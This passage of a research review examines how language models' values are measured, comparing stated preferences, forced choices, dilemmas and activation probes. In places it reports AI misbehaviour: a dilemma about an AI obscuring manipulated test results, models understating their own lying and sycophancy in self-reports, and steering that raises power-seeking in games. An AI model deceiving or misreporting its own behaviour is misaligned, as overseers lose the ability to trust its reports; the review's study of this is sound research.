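Other findings drew less attention. Across 150 US policy proposals, the models' utilities clustered together politically, which the researchers link to earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, though the researchers say this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

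To check that the utilities were stable, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and question wordings, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. This is stronger evidence for the broad ranking than for the comparisons between lives in different countries, because a correlation over a varied list can stay high even when similar options change places.

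### Does forcing a choice create the preference?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries because the prompt gave it no way to treat them equally. They showed GPT-4o every pair of the original study's 11 countries, in both orders, and asked it to rate its preference. One version used a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one country, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. They ran each comparison three times at the original study's temperature and averaged the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each country.

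GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the question's format largely produces the answer, and that researchers shouldn't call the forced ranking a deep bias without checking for effects of format.

Their other experiments show that decisions can be as sensitive to format as questionnaire answers. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, along six cultural dimensions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged 100 pairs of letters for each dimension. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters significantly shifted the ratings on three of the six dimensions. So did telling it to act as a hiring manager,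 a job applicant or a career coach. Some of these changes are less trivial than the paper suggests, since reasoning first could improve a judgement, and a coach may look for different things than an employer does. But a researcher who used only one format would have missed the shifts.

The midpoint result could mean that GPT-4o is indifferent between nationalities, or that it has learned that "No preference" is the approved answer, much as models give flattering answers on personality surveys. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate the second possibility, noting that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. The experiment also covers only one model, and it averages ratings, whereas *Utility Engineering* fitted curves, so it can't directly show how the exchange rates would change.

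Defenders of utility fitting reply that a forced choice can still reveal indifference. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. They argue that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose, and that averaging the two orders correctly records this as a 50% preference for each option. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers also predicted choices left out of the fitting better than utilities fitted without averaging.

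The better fit is weak evidence for their interpretation, because averaging would also improve the fit if models just had a habit of answering "A", whatever the cause. The car example is more convincing, since the habit no longer determines the answer once the stakes differ enough. Either way, the method handles ties sensibly, since a model with no preference between two countries should come out at 50%.

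GPT-4o evidently does lean when it has to choose, because its scores in Khan and colleagues' own four-point version were unequal. How much the lean matters is still disputed. Someone could honestly report having no preference while choosing tea over coffee 60% of the time, but not while being willing to give up ten lives to save one. A useful test would keep the neutral option and make the numbers unequal, such as one life in Japan against five in the United States. A model should pick the five if it values the lives equally, and the one if it has the published exchange rate.

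### Choices with more at stake

Economists treat a buyer's choice as evidence of what the buyer prefers because the buyer pays for it and has to live with the result. Researchers offer models several kinds of choices, which differ in what happens after the model answers.

| Kind of choice | What the model produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking hypothetical outcomes | "A" or "B" | Nothing |
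| Deciding a written dilemma | One of two actions in a story | Nothing outside the story |
| Picking a task and then doing it | A pick, followed by the work | The model has to carry out its pick |
| Responding to a real user | Advice or other text | A person may act on it |

Ranking hypothetical outcomes is the method closest to a survey. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as eliciting stated preferences, because the prompt directly asks the model what it prefers. But the exchange rate can't be inferred from any single answer, so it would be harder for a model to control the overall impression it gives than on the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

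Written dilemmas better hide the values being tested. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 3,000 dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. They started with 1,040 simple yes-or-no questions about AI behaviour, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each into ten detailed scenarios, and sampled from those. In one scenario, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results. Exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients, and the model has to decide whether to obscure the truth in its report.

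The researchers derived 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then identified which of these values support each action. Two human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the values matched the actions, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

If the model reports the manipulation, truthfulness wins a contest against the values behind the other action, such as protection. Thousands of these contests give each value an Elo rating, a type of score that comes from chess. In the standard formula, the chance that value i beats value j depends on the difference between their ratings R:

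P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A value rated 200 points above another should beat it about 76% of the time. The curve has nearly the same shape as the Thurstonian one, but *Utility Engineering* assigns utilities to the outcomes that the model compared, while AIRiskDilemmas assigns ratings to values that another model attached to the actions. Truthfulness therefore gets the win even if the model reports the manipulation because it expects to be caught.

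Chiu and colleagues tested more than 20 models. The flagship models all ranked privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Care, however, ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher is told to grade only technique, but a student's essay contains a coded cry for help about trouble at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, and the other two did not.

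Giving a model more room to reason barely changed its ranking, and model size made little difference in most model families. The ranking depended more on who the decision affected. Across ten models, justice ranked on average 6.9 places higher when it applied to humans than when it applied to other AI systems, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower.

If these rankings reflect something real, they should predict behaviour elsewhere. Chiu and colleagues compared 28 models' value ratings with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the safety scores, when about one would be expected to by chance. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and models that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Many of the models come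 from the same few families, so there are effectively fewer than 28 independent cases. This is still better evidence than the links between values and risky behaviour within the dilemmas, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks, and where truthfulness goes with less deception almost by definition.

A dilemma is still a survey question, because the model reads about a situation and names an action but doesn't carry it out. The format also forces the model to choose. When Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the same dilemmas, some did so almost every time.

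Researchers can go beyond asking a model to choose between tasks by having it do the one it picks. *Utility Engineering* includes tasks among its outcomes, such as spending an hour on an essay about Hume, but the model never has to write the essay. If it did, researchers could see whether it finishes the work, does it badly or switches to something else. The commitment would be weaker than a person's, because a person gives up an hour they could spend in other ways, and a model has no obvious equivalent. But if the model failed to do the task it picked, that would at least be evidence against the supposed preference.

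Analysing real conversations is the method least like a survey. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's responses depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and listed any value that appeared to influence a response, even if Claude hadn't named it. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". In a validation sample, human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time.

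The method produced 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Many others depended on the topic. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

These figures measure how often Claude expresses a value, not how highly it ranks that value. Helpfulness may come first because users mostly ask for help, and a value that Claude would put above everything else may rarely come up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own responses. Nobody set up the conversations to bring two values into conflict, so most of them can't show which one Claude would put first.

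The main exceptions are the 3.0% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted. These typically involved requests for harmful or explicit content, and Claude tended to openly state values such as harm prevention. Because Claude put other values ahead of its usual tendency to help the user, these conversations are the closest the data comes to a revealed ranking, although almost all of them come from situations in which Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse.

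## How far do stated values and choices diverge?

To compare what a model reports with what it chooses, a researcher can turn both into rankings of the same values. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well the two rankings agree. For n values,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks, and Σd² adds up the squares of those differences. Here is an invented example with five values:

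| Value | Stated rank | Revealed rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Care | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Justice | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Creativity | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A short list can produce a high ρ by chance, since 8 of the 120 possible orders of five values give 0.8 or higher when compared with the stated order. With 16 values, unrelated rankings give a ρ above 0.5 or below −0.5 only about one time in 20.

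Ranks don't measure how strong a preference is. If a model favours privacy over truthfulness 51% of the time when asked and 49% of the time when choosing, the two values can swap ranks, and ρ falls as much as it would if a strong preference had reversed.

### Counting contradictions

Some studies look for individual cases in which a model's choice contradicts its statement, instead of comparing rankings. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions that each set one principle against another, such as whether pay should follow contribution. They asked a model each question in 11 wordings to estimate how often it endorses the principle. They then gave the model 124 concrete choices in which each option represented one of the principles. They changed one detail between versions of a choice, such as the decision-maker's gender or the number of people at risk.

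One of the paper's two measures is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle when asked and how often its choices follow it. In the worked example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) but follows it in 5 of 10 choices (50%), a deviation of 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, rises steeply when a model's choices follow a principle it rarely endorsed. It separates the two models more clearly, averaging 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers could not score it.

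Several of the prompts are poor tests of a contradiction. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. The model then plays Peter or Kate and picks someone to date. GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking candidate as Peter and the better-paid one as Kate, which is good evidence of a gender stereotype, but its general answer was only a claim about what people do. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and in the follow-up the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. GPT-4.1 also accepted sacrificing one life to save five, then declined to swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a switch of moral principle, although the general question involved sacrificing only one life. The averages therefore reflect both real inconsistency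 and mismatched questions.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, matched statements to choices more closely. They took 56 specific values from Schwartz's work, such as social power, loyalty and choosing one's own goals, and placed each in 132 settings that combine 12 countries with 11 topics. In each setting, a model stated whether it agreed with the value, and separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. They averaged the answers across eight wordings of each task, which left 7,392 pairs of answers per model.

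The seven models contradicted themselves in 14% to 19% of these pairs. The paper's headline F1 scores look much worse, at 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, where 1 is perfect. They are low partly because F1 counts only the values that a model rejects, and the models reject few. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values when asked and 20 when choosing, and 12 of these are the same. Its answers conflict on only 16 of the 100 values, but its F1 score is (2 × 12)/(20 + 20) = 0.6.

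The direction of the contradictions also differed between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value when asked and then picked the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing a value and then picking the action against it in 903 of its 1,106 contradictions. Agreement also varied by country, with GPT-4o-mini's F1 score at 0.67 in settings in the United States and 0.47 in the Philippines.

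The actions may explain part of the gap. Language models wrote them, and 27 annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample correct. Errors in the remaining 12% could account for a good share of the contradictions. Even a correct label can be debatable. In one example, a model that endorsed loyalty chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The study counts this as disloyal, although plenty of loyal members would do the same.

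### Questionnaires against advice

*Knowing But Not Doing* measures stated values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire and choices with questions based on real problems. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers grouped these into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option expressing a different value. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered both the questionnaire and the advice questions. So did 55 people born and living in the United States, of whom 47 passed the attention checks.

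Each respondent has two profiles of ten numbers, one from the questionnaire and one from how often they picked each value's action. The Pearson correlation, which is like Spearman's but uses scores instead of ranks, was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models to pick the option that best reflected it, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average, so ignorance doesn't explain the models' low figure. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest decline, averaging 3.9% across values and reaching 6.6% for achievement.

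However, the choices may reflect which options are good advice more than what respondents value. In one post, a separated parent complains that the other parent plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner without first discussing it, as they had agreed to do. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, and another is to use one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Someone could choose the meeting simply because it is more likely to work. If the options representing some values are generally better advice, sensible respondents will make similar choices whatever their values. That would help explain why the choice profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, and why the models' average profile correlated with the people's at 0.99.

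Multiple-choice questions also don't test writing, which is most of what assistants do. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, created 4,941 dilemmas in which a user seeks guidance. For each dilemma, a model marked which of the ten values its advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It also wrote the advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Two GPT-4.1 models then judged which values the advice supported.

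When models were tested on the same 500 dilemmas, the match between GPT-4o's advice and its stated values scored 0.45 without reasoning and 0.42 with it, where 1 is perfect and random labels score 0.30. Reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but it raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.50. GPT-4o often brought up power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply.

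These scores probably overstate the conflict, because the method treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral. If a model's stated aim is to encourage six values and its short reply touches on only three, it loses credit for the other three, although the reply doesn't oppose them. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative, since both use the same scoring. It gives little evidence that a model follows its stated values more closely if it reasons first.

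### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much of the gap comes from denying models a neutral answer. They gave 24 models the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues' study. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two conflicting values should take priority, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. They then ranked the values by how often each one was chosen. For the revealed ranking, they used the values' Elo ratings from the dilemmas.

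Each task had a forced version and an expanded one, in which the model could also answer that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The researchers excluded these neutral answers when building the rankings.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; ρ about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
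| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher in general; ρ about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Each of the 24 models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the stated questions. Suppose a model firmly puts privacy above creativity but has no general view on justice against respect. A forced question makes it rank justice and respect anyway, perhaps by the order in which they appear, and that arbitrary answer counts as much as the firm one. Allowing a neutral answer removes the arbitrary comparison, so the ranking depends on the preferences the model states even when it could answer neutrally. Mahajan and colleagues give this explanation for the rise in ρ, and it seems the most likely one. Still, neutral answers can leave little evidence for the ranking. If a model is neutral 95% of the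 time, only 60 decisive answers remain for ranking 16 values.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas has the opposite effect because so few choices remain. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral 3 models gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a ranking based on only a few percent of the decisions is hardly more reliable. A negative ρ in this condition therefore doesn't show that a model acts against its values.

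Whether more capable models appear to have a smaller gap also depends on the question format. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, more capable ones had higher ρ when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). That relationship was no longer significant when the researchers used Pearson's correlation, and it was absent in the other two conditions. This is too little evidence to conclude that the gap closes as models improve.

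Reminding models of their stated priorities did not reliably bring their choices closer to those priorities, as it should have if the models had simply failed to consider them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The prompt defined all 16 values and told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action, compare the two, and pick the action with the higher one. A few small models, including Gemma 3 4B, came modestly closer to their stated ranking. Many moved further away, and the Claude models did so consistently.

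One possible reason is that the models never saw which values the dataset attached to each action. A model could follow the instructions but associate an action with different values, and the scoring would count that as a failure. The number of values also matters. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, which generates scenarios that set two values against each other, reports that putting a detailed value ordering in the system prompt improved the match with a target ranking by 14%. According to Mahajan and colleagues, that study's gain was about 23% for sets of three values and only 4% for a set of six. So instructions can shift a model's choices, but a list of 16 priorities appears to be too long for this method.

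### Two sets of values, or no settled ranking?

A low ρ could mean that the model has one set of priorities that governs how it describes itself and another that governs its choices. It could also mean that the model has no settled priority between many of the values, so the order depends on the format and there is no reason to expect the two orders to match.

The jump from 0.2 to 0.7 favours the second reading, at least for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of its apparent conflict vanished once it could decline to rank values in the abstract. But a model that answers "it depends" can still have definite preferences. For example, it might always protect medical records from a curious employer and always disclose them to save a life, without having a general ranking of privacy and care. An indifferent model would also answer "it depends", but its choice in each case would change with the wording or the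 order of the options.

*Knowing But Not Doing* reports that rewording the prompts changed questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3%, but changed the share of choices going to each value by only 2.5%. That looks more like dependence on context than indifference. The test isn't decisive, because the shares can stay constant even if many individual answers change in ways that cancel out.

Indecision alone doesn't explain why many models shift in the same direction. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* found that models moved from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal values such as user autonomy when they wrote free responses instead of answering multiple-choice questions. In Song and colleagues' study, the models' everyday responses also shifted in a common direction, towards power.

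Models lean especially clearly towards flattering answers when they report on their own harmful behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and giving in to a user's mistaken objection. They also asked each model how often it would behave that way in different situations. The 12 model configurations included recent frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning. On average, the models understated their rates of harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points, and on one evaluation by 42 points. Part of the gap between what models say and what they do therefore looks like a real conflict, strongest where one answer is plainly more flattering. Where the two disagree about which of two respectable values comes first, much of the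 disagreement may arise because the model has no general ranking of those values.

### How the human gap compares

People also fail to act on their stated values. Psychologists call this the value-action gap and have studied it especially in environmental behaviour, where, as Shen and colleagues note, social and practical circumstances get in the way. Someone who cares about the climate may still fly because the train costs twice as much. A model choosing an option in a survey gives up no money or comfort, so a gap of the same size would need a different explanation.

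The correlations between questionnaire and choices, 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, are weaker evidence of a similar gap than they seem. Each profile has only ten values, so the difference between the two correlations means little. Both also appear to be based on group averages. The averages for people and models were very similar, at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the choices, so the two correlations were bound to be similar too. The shared result may come largely from which options make good advice.

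A more useful question is whether a respondent's answers show how that respondent differs from others. For example, do people who score higher on benevolence also choose benevolent actions more often? *Knowing But Not Doing* reports correlations between two people's profiles ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, so people vary enough for the question to make sense. Song and colleagues' human data suggest that the answer is yes, at least for the responses people identify with.

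Models do much worse on a comparable test. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a model's description of its own behaviour correlated with its behaviour across situations at only 0.04. The figure is low partly because models flatly denied the behaviour, and a model that answers 0% for every situation scores zero. When the researchers showed models the exact test questions, the correlation still reached only 0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' self-reports gave 0.35. Frontier models' reports were not significantly more accurate than smaller models'.

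If all models behaved alike, there would be little to find. They nearly did on the evaluation of academic ability, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model. On evaluations in which models had to follow a company's policies while using tools, up to 97% was, yet self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. Those evaluations involve long interactions that are hard to predict from the opening. The single-turn evaluations give cleaner evidence because models saw all the information that defined each situation, and they still did no better when the question was about themselves.

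People flatter themselves too, and a weak link between values and conduct is familiar from human psychology. But a question about "you" reveals no more about a model than a question about AI systems in general, and this seems peculiar to models. Blandfort and Pawar didn't give people the same test, so this contrast with humans depends on combining separate studies.

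## Can human value dimensions be read from a model's activations?

A model's self-reports predict its behaviour poorly, and its choices can shift with the format of the question. Reading activations could avoid both problems, because the researcher doesn't need the model to describe itself or pick an option. Two studies from 2026 looked for Schwartz's values and the moral foundations in open-weight models, mostly with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both found directions that correspond to them, but what those directions reveal about a model's own values is less clear.

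### From conversations to value vectors

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same internal components produce a model's intrinsic value expression, which occurs without anyone asking for it, and its prompted value expression, which follows instructions in the system prompt.

The study used 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, all relevant to Schwartz's values. The model answered the messages with an empty system prompt, and again with a prompt telling it to prioritise a particular value. One such prompt is a profile stating that the model values stimulation, defined as excitement, novelty and challenge. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response expressed the value. On a sample of 300 items, its judgements agreed with those of three human annotators 91.5% of the time.

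The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then took the difference in means between responses that expressed the value and responses that did not. They computed an intrinsic vector for each value at each layer from the unprompted responses, and a prompted vector from the prompted responses. Most experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, and some used models with up to 32 billion parameters.

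The labels could confound a value with the topic of the conversation. In the paper's example for achievement, the response that expresses the value explains how to earn a higher salary, while the other advises someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity. The two responses differ in their attitude to achievement, but they also answer different questions. Averaging over thousands of messages removes accidental differences in topic but not systematic ones. If questions about careers usually get answers that express achievement, the vector will partly represent careers.

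The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value overlap. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always score close to 0, while the matching value vectors score clearly above it. To test what each vector contributes on its own, Han and colleagues removed the overlap:

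v_int⊥ = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] v_prompt

If the vectors had only two entries, say (3, 1) for the intrinsic vector and (4, 0) for the prompted one, the part of the intrinsic vector that the prompted one lacks would be (0, 1). Other analyses used a shared axis that best captures both vectors and a perpendicular axis along which the two differ. One end of the perpendicular axis is unique to intrinsic expression and the other to prompted expression.

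### What the vectors do to questionnaire answers

Han and colleagues then added the vectors to the residual stream while Qwen2.5 7B answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The vectors came from English responses, but the questionnaire was given in English, Chinese, Spanish, French or Korean. In one version the model used the usual six-point scale, and in another it answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answer from 0 to 10. The table shows the change in the targeted value's score, averaged across all ten values and five languages.

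| Vector added | Six-point scale | Free answers, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, prompted direction removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, intrinsic direction removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

A rise of 1.74 is large on a scale whose ends are five points apart. On that scale, the intrinsic vector lost almost three-quarters of its effect when the researchers removed the prompted direction, while the prompted vector lost just over a quarter when they removed the intrinsic one. Han and colleagues infer that prompting adds information that intrinsic expression lacks. But in the free answers both vectors lost about half their effect, so the asymmetry may partly reflect how a model fills in a rating scale. Han and colleagues also report that what is unique to prompted expression relates to following instructions in general, not just instructions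 about values.

These figures are somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers used PVQ scores to choose the layer at which they added each vector. They also used the largest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by less than five points. Smaller models gave worse results. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, at a lower strength, the intrinsic vectors raised scores by 0.80 in English but lowered them by 1.61 in Korean.

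A higher score for the targeted value could also mean that steering makes the model agree with everything. The best evidence against this comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which the player can seek power or act unethically. Steering Qwen2.5 7B with the prompted power vector raised its power-seeking score by 11.3% and its ethical violations score by 12.3%. Steering with the prompted benevolence vector lowered them by 3.1% and 7.5%, and the intrinsic vectors had the same pattern of effects. A general tendency to agree wouldn't explain why the power and benevolence vectors moved the scores in opposite directions. The scores also reflect choices in a game, so the vectors affect more than questionnaire answers.

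### How well the vectors form a circle

If the vectors capture Schwartz's values, values that are neighbours on his circle should have similar vectors. Han and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the ten shared axes from one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. Two components captured 72.5% of the variance. Plotted on those two components, the values formed clusters that match Schwartz's higher-order groups, such as conservation and self-transcendence.

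The researchers measured the match with Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales the axes to fit the theoretical circle as closely as possible and gives an R² of 1 for a perfect fit. They did the same with random directions, because rotation and rescaling can make almost any small set of points look orderly.

| Model | Four groups: shared axes | Four groups: random | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random |
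|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

The R² for the four groups is 0.6 to 0.7, but random directions already reach more than 0.5 because a good fit is easy to get with only four points. The ten values are a stricter test, and there only Qwen2.5 7B beats random directions by more than 0.01. Han and colleagues emphasise that all three models do better than a baseline that shuffles the names of the values (about 0.17). These results are fair evidence for the circle in Qwen2.5 7B and weak evidence in the other two models.

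Even a clear circle could come from the meanings of the value terms alone. An earlier study of the PVQ items found that embeddings of the items' text already recover Schwartz's dimensions. A network that represents what "benevolence" and "universalism" mean should place them close together whether or not it favours either.

### Neurons that push towards a value

A neuron whose fixed output vector points along a value vector pushes the residual stream towards that value whenever it is active. Han and colleagues call these neurons value neurons. For each value, they projected every neuron's fixed vector onto the plane containing the intrinsic and prompted vectors, and kept the 15% with the largest projections. They classed a neuron as shared, intrinsic-unique or prompted-unique if it lay within 30 degrees of the corresponding axis.

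Each class covers an equal slice of the plane, so random vectors would fall into the three classes in about equal numbers. In Qwen2.5 7B, shared neurons outnumbered each of the other classes at every threshold the researchers tried, with counts from 5,663 to 36,929. Multiplying neuron activity by seven raised PVQ scores across the five languages by an average of 1.44 points for shared neurons, 0.86 for prompted-unique neurons and 0.39 for intrinsic-unique neurons. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, amplifying any of the three classes lowered the average score.

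To learn what the neurons respond to, the researchers ran 50,000 short web passages through the model and had GPT-4o-mini summarise the ten that activated each neuron most. Some summaries fit the theory well. A shared neuron for tradition responds to spiritual and religious practices, and one for universalism responds to societal ideals. The neurons unique to each condition also differ plausibly. Prompted-unique neurons for security respond to words such as "warning" and "threat", while intrinsic-unique neurons for achievement respond to passages that mention personal projects and setbacks without naming achievement.

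Only 5.0% to 8.7% of the selected neurons had an identifiable connection to values, depending on the threshold. The paper lists the same three shared neurons for conformity and power, and one of them responds to recurring intervals such as "daily" and "monthly". This fits Peng and colleagues' point that single neurons usually respond to several unrelated concepts. Value neurons in this sense push the stream towards a value vector, but most don't represent the value themselves.

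### Moral foundations without assistant training

Han and colleagues' main models had all been trained as assistants. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, instead studied three models from the research institute Ai2 that had learned only to continue text (OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B). He used six moral foundations, adding liberty to the usual five. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had generated 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of matching length, structure and topic. He trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, and tested it on the other eight.

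In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. This suggests the foundations are easy to decode, but the exact accuracy is uncertain because a perfect score on only 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The probes were already at least 93.8% accurate at the earliest layer, where the network has processed little context, so some of that accuracy probably comes from individual words.

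Each probe's weights also form a direction. The cosine similarities between the six directions would be close to 1 if the network had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated. In the middle and later layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average was 0.26. When Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral distinctions, including past against present tense and positive against negative sentiment, the average was only 0.013. So the moral directions are distinct but share a common component.

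When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences, the concepts' directions had an average similarity of 0.53 because they all pointed away from the same neutral text. Pairing each sentence with a matched neutral one avoids this problem. The common component could still represent emotion, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting, and he acknowledges that he didn't run the control that would test this.

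A probe learns from labels, so it can find a distinction that accounts for little of the variation in the activations. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also used an algorithm to group the moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B by the similarity of their activations, without the foundation labels. He compared the groups with the foundations using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The best layer scored 0.032. The activations contain information that separates care from loyalty, but most of the variation between moral sentences comes from other differences.

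The directions also showed no sign of the division between individualizing and binding foundations. Care and sanctity (also called purity) were the most consistent pair, although the theory puts them in different groups. The statistical test for the division could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, and even a best-fitting predicted split would give a p-value of 0.10. But in OLMo-2 1B, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth, so nothing suggests that a better test would find it.

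Reblitz-Richardson repeated the exercise with vignettes that other researchers had written and validated on people. In OLMo-2 7B, the two directions for the same foundation had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.21. That is more than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but most of each direction still depends on the texts used to find it. There were only five vignettes per foundation, which would lower the agreement.

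### Understanding a value and holding it

Models never trained as assistants are very unlikely to have learned these distinctions in order to act on them. To predict how a story continues, a network has to distinguish cruelty from disloyalty, because readers and other characters react to them differently. OLMo-2 1B acquired the common moral component within its first 5,000 training steps. One would expect such directions in any system that understands moral language, even one that favours no moral foundation over another.

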